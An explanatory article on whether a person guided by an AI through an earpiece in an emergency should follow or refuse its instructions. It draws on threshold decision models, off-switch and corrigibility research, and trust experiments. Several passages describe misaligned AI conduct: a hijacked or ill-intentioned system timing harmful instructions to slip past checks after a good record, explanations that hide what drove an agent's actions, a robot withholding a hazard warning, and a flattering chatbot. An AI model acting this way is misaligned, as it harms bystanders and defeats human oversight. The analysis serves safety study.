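# Following or refusing an AI system that acts through a person's body in an emergency

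## What it means for an AI system to act through a person

An AI system acts through a person when it observes a scene, decides what should happen next and tells someone on the spot to do it. A camera, a microphone and an earpiece are enough, if the person is willing to follow the system's directions. This matters most in emergencies, because whoever is nearest to a casualty or a crime seldom knows what to do, and the people who do know may be minutes away. How much the person should still decide for herself is an open question.

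Suppose a car has knocked down a cyclist, and his thigh is bleeding heavily. A passer-by kneels next to him, wearing an earpiece and glasses with a built-in camera. An AI system receives the video and sound, and tells her to fold a scarf, lay it on the wound and lean on it with both hands. She does. The camera shows blood soaking through, so the system tells her to add a second layer and press harder. Engineers call this cycle of measuring, acting and measuring again a control loop. A thermostat runs one when it reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and reads the temperature again. Here the passer-by's arms take the place of the heater. She is the operator, the person who carries out the instructions with her own body, and the AI system is the instructing system.

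The loop does not fit the usual way of sorting AI by its contact with the physical world. *Physical AI* (2026) sets out a scale that begins with digital tools, which help people decide but leave all the action to them, and reserves the name "Physical AI" for systems that close the loop in the real world. The roadside system closes the loop even though a person takes all the action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists human operators alongside robotic bodies, software interfaces and organisations as channels through which an AI system can have effects. Rosenberg (2026), a virtual-reality pioneer writing about wearable assistants, uses feedback to distinguish a tool, which takes in what its user does and amplifies it, from an assistant that sees and hears, which also produces output that changes what the user does next.

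Much of the equipment is already on sale. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), which treats smart glasses as platforms for AI, lists consumer models from Meta, Alibaba and Xiaomi. It names functions such as tracking a procedure step by step, spotting errors unprompted and bringing in a remote expert, though these may not work at a roadside. Better cameras will also not give the system a sense of touch. It gets only pictures and sound, while the operator can feel what is under her hands. If there is a shard of glass beneath the scarf, she may feel it before the camera shows it.

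### Advice, command and direct movement

The instructing system can control the operator to different degrees. It can advise her, telling her what would help ("that leg needs pressure") while she decides whether and how to do it. Psychologists used earpieces this way in the 1970s to coach mothers as they dealt with their children. *Voices off* (Holmes and Pick, 2019) recounts that the mothers heard prompts and suggestions rather than lines to repeat. The system can also command her step by step, breaking the task into movements and giving each one when the last is done. The operator still moves her own muscles but does not need to know the plan. Finally, the system can bypass her will and move her body directly, for instance with electrical muscle stimulation (EMS), which sends small currents through the skin to contract the muscles.

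*Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco et al., 2026) describes a similar range, drawn up after a week-long seminar of 24 experts. It runs from prompts that leave both the movement and the final decision to the user, to interventions that make resistance difficult or impossible in the moment.

Refusal becomes harder as the system moves from advice to commands to muscle stimulation. An operator can reject advice by doing something else. If she rejects a command, she stops in the middle of a plan she has never seen, and may not know whether stopping is worse than finishing. To refuse muscle stimulation, she has to overpower her own arm or tear off the electrodes.

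Commands also differ in how detailed they are, which affects her discretion, meaning the range of instructions she may question, change or decline. "Stop the bleeding" leaves her nearly everything to decide, while "Move your left hand two centimetres up" leaves her almost nothing. The second command is also hard to judge, because she can't see the purpose of so small a movement.

### The operator as gate and as hands

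In AI policy writing, the "human in the loop" is usually someone who approves what a machine is about to do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the idea to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the human's responses help to train the model. In aviation and weapons, the machine carries out the action and the human gives permission. Similarly, when a programmer clicks "approve", an AI agent edits the files.

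The operator beside the cyclist carries out every physical step and is the last person who can stop it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a distinction that clarifies her position. A human is *in* the loop if the process cannot produce its output without her contribution, and *on* the loop if the process produces its output by default but she can prevent or change it. According to the paper, which term applies depends on the process being considered. The system produces its instruction whether or not the operator likes it, so she is not in the loop for the instruction. She is in the loop for the physical act, because there is no pressure on the wound unless she leans. Her role is unusual, though, because she has no separate moment of approval. Unlike someone who reads a request and then clicks to approve it, an operator who obeys promptly approves the step by doing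 it.

With muscle stimulation, the person's arm would move unless she prevented it, so the system would no longer need her approval to act. Baum and Laux find the same distinction in an older scale of automation levels, between a computer that acts if the human approves and one that gives the human a limited time to veto.

In one respect, the operator is better placed than the programmer. Mitchell and colleagues describe AI agents that produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them, and users who approve so many requests that they stop reading them. A system that instructs a person can act only as fast as her hands, and she can see what it is acting on. But the work also occupies her hands and her attention. Mitchell and colleagues list the powers that the EU's AI Act expects a human overseer to have. The operator can disregard or override an instruction, but she often can't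 reverse an output, because what she has done to a body may be permanent.

How well the operator can check the system also depends on how much she sees for herself. Baum and Laux contrast a radiologist, who examines the image as well as the AI system's markings on it, with a surgeon whose judgement depends on an augmented-reality display of structures beneath the tissue. The operator is somewhere between them, because she sees the blood herself but learns what it means mostly from the system's voice. She can therefore contradict the system about the scarf but, without training, hardly about the artery.

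### Where a supervisor fits

A supervisor, such as an emergency dispatcher, may also follow the exchange and be able to correct or stop it. In the direct chain, the instructing system speaks to the operator while the dispatcher listens. In the relayed chain, the system speaks to the dispatcher, who then tells the operator what to do.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the listening dispatcher is a switch and the relaying dispatcher is a gate. If the listening dispatcher is distracted for ten seconds, the operator hears ten seconds of unchecked instructions and may take the dispatcher's silence for consent. The operator hears nothing while the relaying dispatcher is distracted.

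Relaying instructions takes time and creates another chance for mistakes. *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) provides the closest measurement of the delay. In its experiments, a researcher typed what a participant said into a chatbot, then spoke the chatbot's reply into the earpiece of a woman who repeated it aloud. In the ten conversations that were timed, she took an average of about four to six seconds to answer, depending on the experiment and the chatbot. Typing and slow chatbots explain part of that delay, since people who merely repeat speech can do so within a few hundred milliseconds. A dispatcher who only echoes the system would therefore delay the operator very little but would also give her little protection. A longer delay is worthwhile when the dispatcher uses it to think.

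Holmes and Pick report that a young man repeating words that the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent him by radio said Plato was "a great falafeler". A similar mistake in a dose or a direction could cause harm.

### Two errors and three sources of wrong instructions

The operator can go wrong by following a wrong instruction or by refusing a right one. Many errors of the first kind come from what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is mistaken. Outside emergencies, both errors usually do little harm. For example, someone who doubts a recipe can look it up, and following a bad one only spoils a meal.

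An emergency makes it more dangerous both to follow a wrong instruction and to refuse a right one. A wrong instruction acts on a body at once, so it does harm before anyone has reviewed it. A right one loses value with every second of delay. The cyclist, for example, keeps bleeding while the operator wonders about the scarf. Refusing a right instruction, or even pausing to think it over, can therefore do as much harm as a blunder.

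How the operator should guard against a wrong instruction depends on why it is wrong. In the simplest case, the system is trying to help the cyclist but has misread the scene, perhaps because the glass under the scarf does not show on camera. The operator's own senses protect against this kind of mistake, and telling the system what she feels may be enough to correct it.

The system may also have aims other than the good of the people in front of it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) calls relationships between people and AI systems "layered", because the company that provides the system also shapes the exchange. A system that a company has trained above all to avoid liability might tell the operator to stand back when she ought to press. Its errors would then follow a pattern, and asking it for reasons would help less. Even without such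 an aim, the reasons it gave might mislead her. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents gave explanations that did not reflect what had driven their actions.

Finally, an intruder may have taken over the system and may be choosing its words while the voice stays the same. In that case, the system's good record is no reason to trust it, and asking the same voice again won't help. She needs a source the intruder doesn't control, such as a dispatcher on another line.

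These cases can sound alike to the person kneeling. Rosenberg argues that, with wearable assistants in general, the wearer does not know whether she, the AI agent or the company behind it is in control. He would forbid such assistants to use closed-loop influence to talk the wearer into anything she has not asked for help with. Even when she has asked, he would allow it only for medical, health and educational uses, with consent case by case. That rule could allow an assistant to help with a bleeding leg, but it would not allow one to direct a bystander to tackle a thief.

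### Cyranoids, echoborgs and the Whispering Earring

People spoke under radio control long before AI systems could direct them. From 1977 until his death in 1984, Milgram studied what he called cyranoids, after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which an eloquent man supplies a handsome one with words of love. A hidden "source" spoke into a microphone, and a "medium" with a receiver in the ear repeated the words to someone who didn't know about the arrangement. According to Holmes and Pick, none of the 20 participants in Milgram's first formal experiment thought that their partner was getting the words by radio, though eight suspected a confederate of some kind. Milgram was already famous for experiments in which people obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Alex Gillespie, a psychologist who later revived the cyranoid method, told Slate (2014) that Milgram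 may have seen cyranoids as a sequel to that work, but described this as speculation.

In a 1979 grant application, Milgram also proposed testing whether a psychological expert at a distance could instruct, or even script, police officers facing a hostage-taker or a person threatening suicide. He never ran the study. He held that the medium was always free to refuse or alter a line, but his reviewers were less sure, and his old mentor Jerome Bruner urged him to monitor how delivering the messages affected the medium. Milgram also noted that the source has "another individual to absorb and appear responsible" for what is said. Similarly, when an operator carries out a bad order from an instructing system, onlookers see the operator doing it.

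Corti and Gillespie replaced the hidden human with a chatbot and called the result an echoborg, a person whose words, and potentially movements, come wholly or partly from a computer program. In one of their experiments, people chatted for ten minutes with what they took to be another participant. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who read the chatbot's replies on a screen said they had felt they were dealing with a computer, compared with 3 of the 20 who heard the same kind of replies from a woman. Most of those 20 did think she was acting or following a script. Similarly, an operator in the relayed chain hears a dispatcher and may never suspect that the judgement is a machine's.

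The comparison is limited because the samples were small, the meetings were face to face, and Corti and Gillespie questioned the people across the table rather than the woman with the earpiece. Their results show how an echoborg appears to others, but not how readily she would obey.

The best-known statement of the worry about obeying too readily is a short story now called "The Whispering Earring", which Scott Alexander (2012) published on his blog in the post *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*. The earring first tells any wearer that she would do better to take it off. If she keeps it on, it advises her on the major decisions of her life, then on breakfast, and eventually on single muscles ("Contract your biceps muscle about thirty-five percent of the way"), until she responds by reflex. The advice is always right. Wearers become rich and well loved, but the priests who prepare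 their bodies for burial find that the parts of the brain used for deliberation have wasted away.

*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* disputes the story's usual moral, which it describes as a warning against handing one's agency to an optimiser that seems benevolent. A reader who commented on the original post saw no loss, and asked why it matters who is living a life if the life is happy. Alexander replied by asking whether she would swallow a parasite that ate her brain and then lived her life better than she had. Someone raised a similar objection to the later essay, arguing that the earring cannot count as a copy of its wearer because it makes better decisions than the wearer would have.

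Alexander makes the earring infallible, so the operator can no longer err by obeying, and every refusal is a mistake. The only possible reason left to keep one's discretion is the value of deciding for oneself. That value is small for someone kneeling by a cyclist, because she would give up deciding for only a few minutes and a stranger's life may depend on her doing so. Her reason for keeping her discretion has to be that the voice might be wrong.

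Another of Alexander's readers proposed a rule for that kind of doubt. He would wear the earring a day or two a week and do as it said, but take it off for a month as soon as it told him to do something he could see no plausible rationale for. This rule could work badly at the roadside, because an untrained person may see no rationale for a good instruction.

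## Deciding whether to follow: probability, harm and time

Whether an operator should follow an instruction depends on how likely it is to be right, how much good it does if it is right and how much harm it does if it is wrong. The operator can use the same arithmetic that doctors use to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis.

### The follow threshold

Let p be the probability that an instruction is right. If it is right and the operator follows it, the gain is B. If it is wrong and she follows it, the harm is H. Refusing counts as zero. On average, following is then worth

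pB − (1 − p)H.

This is more than zero, and so better than refusing, when

p > H/(B + H).

The fraction on the right is the follow threshold. If the possible gain equals the possible harm, the threshold is one half. If the gain is much larger than the harm, she should follow even a doubtful instruction.

Refusal can harm the cyclist even though it is counted as zero. B measures how much better off he is if the operator presses on his wound than if she doesn't, so it already includes the blood he would lose if she refused. B therefore depends on what else could happen. If a nurse is about to take over, refusing does him little harm, so B shrinks and the threshold rises.

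The medical version comes from *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980). *The threshold model revisited* sets it out with four outcomes, since the patient may or may not have the disease and the doctor may or may not treat it. B is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and H is how much it harms one who doesn't. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of low and high thresholds. Malaria kills quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable. But doctors want to be nearly certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before starting chemotherapy.

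Emergency instructions can differ just as widely. Suppose a system tells one operator to start chest compressions on a man who has collapsed, and another to use force against a man it takes for a thief. Let B = 10 and H = 1 for the compressions, and B = 1 and H = 10 for the force. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what resuscitation or an arrest achieves. The follow threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, for the compressions and 10/11, or about 0.91, for the force.

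Lawyers sometimes derive the same 0.91 from William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. For an operator with this threshold, the ratio of right instructions refused to wrong instructions followed also depends on how many instructions are wrong and how well she can tell the wrong ones from the right ones, so it need not be ten to one.

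Suppose that both instructions have a 95% chance of being right. That may be too high for the instruction to use force on the suspect, since a system that watches for something as rare as a crime can raise many false alarms. At 95%, both instructions are above their thresholds, and following them is worth 9.45 on average for the compressions and 0.45 for the force. If the operators could only obey or refuse, both should obey.

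### When a check is worth making

An operator can also check an instruction before acting on it, by looking more closely, asking the system a question or calling someone. Suppose her check catches a share d of wrong instructions but also rejects a share f of right ones by mistake. It takes t minutes, and each minute of delay costs c. A right instruction that passes the check is worth only B − ct, because the help arrives late. A wrong one that passes still does its full harm. With the check, the average value is

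p(1 − f)(B − ct) − (1 − p)(1 − d)H.

Comparing this with the value of following at once shows that the check pays when

(1 − p)dH > p[fB + (1 − f)ct].

The left side is the harm the check prevents, and the right side is the good lost when the check rejects right instructions or delays the ones it accepts. The formula leaves out any loss from delaying a wrong instruction. This slightly overstates the value of checks, because the person might have used that time to do the right thing.

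If the check takes no time, the condition becomes

d/f > pB/((1 − p)H).

The ratio d/f, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the operator is to reject a wrong instruction than a right one. It measures how well she can tell the two apart. Kaplow (2014), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, notes that such ratios are much more familiar in medicine than in law, and argues that they can clarify many legal standards, including the burden of proof. The operator's discretion improves the outcome only if d/f is high enough, and the ratio she needs rises as the system becomes more reliable.

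If both operators use the same check, with d = 0.6 and f = 0.1, they are six times as likely to reject a wrong instruction as a right one. For chest compressions, the check increases the expected value only if this ratio exceeds 190. At a ratio of six, it prevents an average harm of 0.03 but gives up an average benefit of 0.95, so the value drops from 9.45 to 8.53. For force against the suspect, the ratio only has to exceed 1.9. The check prevents 0.30 of harm and gives up about 0.10 of benefit, so the value rises from 0.45 to about 0.66.

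| | Chest compressions | Force against a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if right and followed (B) | 10 | 1 |
| Harm if wrong and followed (H) | 1 | 10 |
| Follow threshold | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Value of following at once | 9.45 | 0.45 |
| d/f that a check needs | 190 | 1.9 |
| Value with the check, ignoring delay | 8.53 | 0.66 |
| Values of p for which checking is best | 0.04 to 0.38 | 0.82 to 0.98 |

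Delay widens the gap between the two cases. Suppose each minute of delay removes a tenth of the gain in both. Even a perfect check on the compressions, one that caught every wrong instruction and passed every right one, would be worth making only if it took about three seconds or less. The imperfect check on the use of force is still worth making if it takes up to 2.4 minutes, though that limit would be shorter if the suspect were about to escape.

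The last row of the table applies another result of Pauker and Kassirer, who worked out two threshold probabilities for a doctor who can order a test. She should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only in between. An operator told to start compressions should therefore stop to check only if she thinks the instruction is more likely wrong than right. The operator facing the suspect should check over a range of probabilities that includes the follow threshold of 0.91. If p were 0.85, she should refuse if she couldn't check, but if she could, she could follow the instructions that passed. In this case, discretion lets her follow more of the system's instructions, because she no longer has to refuse every doubtful one.

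An operator can also choose how strict to make her check. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, notes that the usual threshold models treat a test's error rates as fixed, although many tests give a graded result and the doctor chooses the cutoff. According to Mungan, ignoring that choice leads to too little testing. The operator beside the collapsed man could decide to reject the instruction only if he is sitting up and talking. This check might catch only 30% of wrong instructions, but if it rejected only one right instruction in a thousand, the ratio of those two rates would be 300. That exceeds the required 190, provided she can do the check while getting into position.

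A narrow check does not require much expertise. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) simulated a software agent crossing a grid with patches of lava, with an overseer that did not know where the agent was going. When the overseer stepped in, it picked at random among the moves that avoided immediate danger. The agent learned to ask for oversight near the lava, the overseer learned to step in there, and they completed the task without any safety violations. However, the overseer could recognise lava perfectly, and few dangers in a real emergency are so easy to recognise.

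A person's doubts can also be worse than useless. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. An operator like that would have a d/f below one, and her check would do harm even in the case of the suspect. People often misjudge when to override an algorithm even when they know things it doesn't, according to *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advising.

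Judges who receive algorithmic recommendations differ in how well they decide. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of that research, reports a study in which a subset of judges did better than the algorithm. It also describes work by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that a convict's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. An operator who hesitates over a suspect may likewise be reacting to how he looks, and her hesitation would then be little evidence that the instruction is wrong. Anyone who gives operators discretion over the use of force should therefore measure d and f instead of assuming that a human check helps.

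### When the instruction may serve a harmful plan

This section has so far covered only wrong instructions that are honest mistakes. An intruder who has taken over the system, or a system with harmful aims of its own, could do far more damage than a mistake would. Either can also choose harmful instructions that will pass the operator's check, so a check that catches 60% of honest mistakes may catch none of these deliberate ones.

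Let q be the chance that the instruction serves such a plan, M the harm the plan does with her help, and V the value of following when the system is honest. Following is then worth (1 − q)V − qM on average, so it pays only if

q < V/(V + M).

For the chest compressions, V is 9.45. If the worst anyone could do by ordering them is hurt a man who didn't need them (M = 1), the limit on q is 0.90, and the operator should go ahead even if she strongly suspects the system. For the use of force, V is 0.45. If the worst case is that the "thief" is really a guard and the plan is to get him out of the way before an attack (M = 1000), the limit falls to 0.00045, or about 1 in 2,200. Her check raises V only to about 0.66, which moves the limit to roughly 1 in 1,500.

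The same formula appears in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), which models a human overseeing a machine that has more information than she does about the risks of its actions. In its example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken. If overseeing carries no penalty, the human should step in once the chance of a broken bracket exceeds 430/1270, or about 0.34. She puts it at 0.30, which gives the grab an expected value of 49, so she lets the robot proceed. But the robot's sensors have already detected the broken bracket. It doesn't ask her to intervene, because it predicts that she would trust it anyway, and the stack collapses.

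Tong's remedy is a signal that both sides understand. If the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, and the human knows this, she stops the grab whenever it asks. An honest instructing system could likewise warn its operator when it is unsure of a step. But the signal works because Tong's robot and human have the same goal. An intruder would give the dangerous instruction without a warning, and an operator who had learned to relax when she heard none would be easier to exploit.

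The operator also has no good way to estimate q. Nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 10,000 by listening to a voice, yet in the case of the suspect she should refuse at 1 in 1,000 and follow at 1 in 10,000. A good record helps less than it seems to. If harmful instructions came at random, the system would have to give about 6,700 instructions without a harmful one for her to be 95% confident that q was below the limit. But they may not come at random, because someone with a plan can behave well until the moment that matters.

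Limiting M protects her even when her estimate of q is badly wrong. Suppose she believes that q is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100. With M = 1000, she expects to gain about 0.35 by following but loses 9.55 on average. With M = 1, the same mistake barely matters, because she expects to gain 0.45 and gains 0.44. Lowering M from 1000 to 1 also raises the limit on q from 1 in 2,200 to almost 1 in 3. She might keep M low by agreeing to watch a suspect and describe him, but never to grab him.

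This argument resembles one about off switches. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a shutdown button should work even if the designers made critical errors in the machine's initial beliefs or goals. It proposes a small, verified module that can override the machine whatever else has gone wrong. An operator's flat refusal to do certain things is similar because it does not depend on what she believes about the system.

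M can be hard to limit, however, because the harm may not come from the step itself. Carrying a bag across a station is harmless unless the bag contains something dangerous. Even the compressions could be meant to keep the operator on her knees while someone is harmed across the street. Whoever sets the limit has to consider what a step makes possible elsewhere, as well as its effect on the person the operator is treating.

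### The off-switch game with the roles reversed

For about a decade, researchers have studied the opposite problem, in which a machine decides whether to defer to a human. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action but is unsure how much it would benefit the human it serves. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +3 or −2 to her, and switching off is worth zero. Acting at once has an average value of 0.5. If the robot waits, and the human knows the action's value and chooses sensibly, she allows it when it is worth +3 and switches the robot off when it is worth −2, so the average is 1.5.

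If the human is rational, waiting for her choice is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem that free information can't make a rational person's decisions worse on average. The robot learns from the human's choice whether the action is good, but it learns less if she sometimes chooses badly. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which they say should not offer the child a big red off switch.

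The paper derives a formula for how much the robot gains by waiting when the human makes random mistakes. The gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow the real value of the action. It shrinks when the robot has strong reason to think its best guess is right and the human is likely to overrule it. An operator's check involves the same trade-off, and her d/f corresponds to the human's reliability.

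In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a robot that receives orders from a human who knows what she wants but may order the wrong thing. The robot can obey each order, or it can use the orders so far to work out what she wants and act on that. They prove that blind obedience is the best policy only if the human never gives a wrong order. Otherwise, a robot with an accurate picture of the human does better by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, though, a robot that failed to account for some of the things the human cared about could do worse than one that always obeyed.

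Much of this also applies when the human defers to the system. An operator who is unsure what to do gains by following a system that has more knowledge and the same goal. Blind obedience would be her best policy only if the system never erred, as with the Whispering Earring. The result about missing factors also applies to an untrained person. A passer-by who judges by the cyclist's cries might stop pressing because she is hurting him, even though she should be judging by his blood loss. Until she knows which signs matter, she may do better by obeying the system.

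The operator still holds the off switch, because she can stop the action. When the instruction is to start compressions and her own check is too crude to help, she is in something like the position of the toddler in the self-driving car. But unlike the car, which can keep driving without the toddler's consent, the system can act only if she follows its instructions.

The assumption of a shared goal does not carry over. In both papers, the machine serves the human, and her preferences determine what counts as a good result. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should, for now, err on the side of obedience, which protects people from an overconfident machine. An operator who adopted the same rule would instead risk carrying out the machine's mistakes or an intruder's wishes. She can rely on the system for where to press, but its instructions don't determine how much harm to a suspect is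 acceptable.

The paper also has the robot obey its first ten orders while it tests its own judgement against them. If it would often have disagreed, it concludes that it is missing something and keeps obeying. It could be dangerous for an operator to copy this, because someone could give ten good instructions and then a harmful one.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. At the roadside, each side has information that the other lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a side that knows everything the other knows can safely decide alone, but when neither does, the machine can be wrong to always defer to the human. In their example, an AI assistant has code that will delete some files but doesn't know which version of the operating system the human has. The human knows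 the version but can't tell which version the code is for. Old code on the new system fails with little damage, while new code on the old system crashes the computer. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks, and 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

An operator and an instructing system could divide decisions in the same way. The operator would follow at once when a mistake would do little harm and use her own knowledge when it could be serious. Garber and colleagues also find that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone. An operator who feels glass under the scarf can report it in a second, but describing everything her hands feel would take much longer, and the cyclist would keep bleeding.

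Their model, like the original game, assumes that asking has no drawbacks. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* drops that assumption and describes a household robot that asks whether to switch itself off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. Such a robot would be safe but nearly useless. Checking every step also creates more chances for error. If an operator wrongly rejects 10% of correct instructions, and her mistakes are independent, she has only about a 35% chance of accepting all ten correct instructions in a ten-movement task. The essay suggests asking people about short, simple actions, because they can judge these better than long plans. But an operator who is told to move her left hand up two centimetres can't judge that step on its own, and would do better to ask once what the procedure is meant to achieve.

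*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a machine dealing with a fallible human leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what she wants. Similarly, an operator who is certain that she knows best has no reason to listen to a fallible system, and she will refuse its right instructions along with its wrong ones.

### Doing the sums before the emergency

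People don't work through equations in an emergency. Even in hospitals, clinicians usually weigh harm and benefit by intuition, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. Estimating p, B, H, d, f and q before acting would take an operator longer than most of the checks those estimates are meant to assess.

These calculations are for people who write rules before an emergency. *Rational decision making in medicine* reports that doctors typically use this kind of analysis to decide whether treatments are worth their cost and to develop guidelines for practice. *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* explains why Pauker and Kassirer's method suits the bedside. The threshold is set before the patient arrives, so the doctor only has to judge how likely the disease is and compare that probability with the threshold. The people who write an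 operator's rules can estimate B, H and c for each kind of instruction from medical or police records, and they can measure d and f by giving volunteers a mixture of right and wrong instructions in drills. The operator could then have even less to do than the doctor, because she would only need to remember which instructions to follow at once, which to check and which to refuse.

Rule-writers do not always need precise numbers. In the invented example, the probability that an instruction to start compressions is right could fall from 0.95 to 0.38 before stopping to check became worthwhile, so a rule to start at once would still be right even if the estimates were far off. The rule for using force depends much more on the exact probability. With the same check, an operator should follow the instruction without checking at 0.99, check at 0.90 and refuse outright at 0.80. Rule-writers who can't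 estimate the probability that closely should choose the rule that does the least damage if the estimate is wrong, which usually means forbidding force or requiring a supervisor's approval.

Better data would not settle every disagreement about the numbers. When an operator tackles a suspect, a victim may benefit while an innocent man is harmed, so comparing B with H means weighing losses to different people. The formula also gives the same weight to an injury the operator causes as to an equal injury she fails to prevent, though many people would give more weight to the one she causes. The rule-writers can allow for this by raising H, which raises the follow threshold. If they believe she must never injure an innocent person, however great the benefit to others, no value of H will express that, and they will have to rule out the instruction altogether.

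## How people respond when a machine tells them what to do

The value of an operator's check depends on d, the share of wrong instructions she rejects, and f, the share of right ones she rejects. Only experiments can measure these rates. The experiment closest to the roadside scene took place at a US university in early 2024. Grace, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, asked 25 people with no first-aid training to treat a mannequin with a deep shoulder wound while a research assistant pumped fake blood through it. A phone rang, and ChatGPT answered as an emergency call-taker. The researchers had told ChatGPT to give authoritative instructions of fewer than 30 words and to ask one question at a time.

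Trained evaluators then scored the first aid from 1 to 5, based on whether the person had found the wound, covered it with cloth or gauze, pressed firmly and kept pressing until the end. Twenty of the 25 scored 2 or less and failed the task. On a trust scale from 5 to 25, those who failed gave ChatGPT an average of 18.6, and the five who succeeded gave it 18.0. One woman with the lowest possible first-aid score gave it the full 25 points for trust, while the woman with the best score gave it 14.

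The participants mostly answered the system's questions and did little to direct the conversation. Only 11% of their turns contained a question, and none contained a command, such as telling the system to wait or repeat a step.

They had good reason to ask more, because the instructions varied widely between sessions. ChatGPT told 96% of the participants to press on the wound and 92% to use a cloth, but it told only 72% to keep pressing and 48% to check how bad the bleeding was. It told 52% to reposition the body and 20% to use or look for a tourniquet, although Grace and colleagues note that such steps are wrong for many wounds and can cause harm. In one session, a woman reported that the bleeding was not slowing. ChatGPT told her to keep pressing, asked about signs of shock, said help was on its way, and ended the call.

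Bad instructions don't fully explain the failures. People who failed heard much the same instructions as people who succeeded, and 95% of those who failed were told to press. Some of them must have received the right instruction and carried it out badly, or stopped too soon. ChatGPT had no camera, so its only information was what they told it. Because d and f cover only following a wrong instruction and refusing a right one, they miss the operator who tries to follow a right instruction and doesn't notice that she is doing it badly.

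The experiment was small and had no comparison group that worked alone or with a human dispatcher, so it can't show whether ChatGPT helped or hindered. It also used a long-outdated model, which the paper calls ChatGPT-3. Newer models may give better first-aid instructions, but that alone would not make people better at noticing bad ones.

Trust also did not match results in a more recent experiment outside first aid. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and Deng, 2025) compared two chatbots that helped novices with a complex problem. One chatbot endorsed the novices' misconceptions and the other corrected them. Unhelpful over-reliance occurred in 47.4% of interactions with the flattering chatbot and 3% with the other. The novices still rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% did not notice the flattery.

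### A guide robot in a staged fire

People may follow a machine even after they have watched it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. With some of them, it first entered the wrong room and drove round in circles. While the volunteers sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left through the door they had come in by, which had exit signs. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had seen it make the earlier mistake.

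*In emergencies, should you trust a robot?* (2016), the university's own account, reports a total of 42 volunteers and some further tests. In one, an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down, but they followed it anyway. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the fire. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette's team considered that the volunteers may have trusted the university not to put them in danger. The team also suggested that people might have been polite, or might have thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. These explanations fit the people who headed for the dark room well, since anyone who believed the fire was real had a strong reason to turn back. But people who only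 wanted to finish the experiment would have had no reason to care about the robot's errors during the fire, and some volunteers did care.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. The experiment can't separate deference to the robot from trust in the people who ran the study, and an operator might have both. If a voice answers when she calls an emergency number, she will probably assume that someone competent has tested it, and an intruder could exploit that assumption.

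Later studies by the same group build on the experiment without repeating it. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) moves the evacuation into virtual reality and notes that the earlier work left many factors unexplored. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, filmed 14 people in a physical evacuation but used the recordings to predict how evacuees move. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that, in the group's earlier simulations, people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. Obedience may therefore fall well below 100% when other people are present, as they often are at an accident.

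### Giving up a correct judgement

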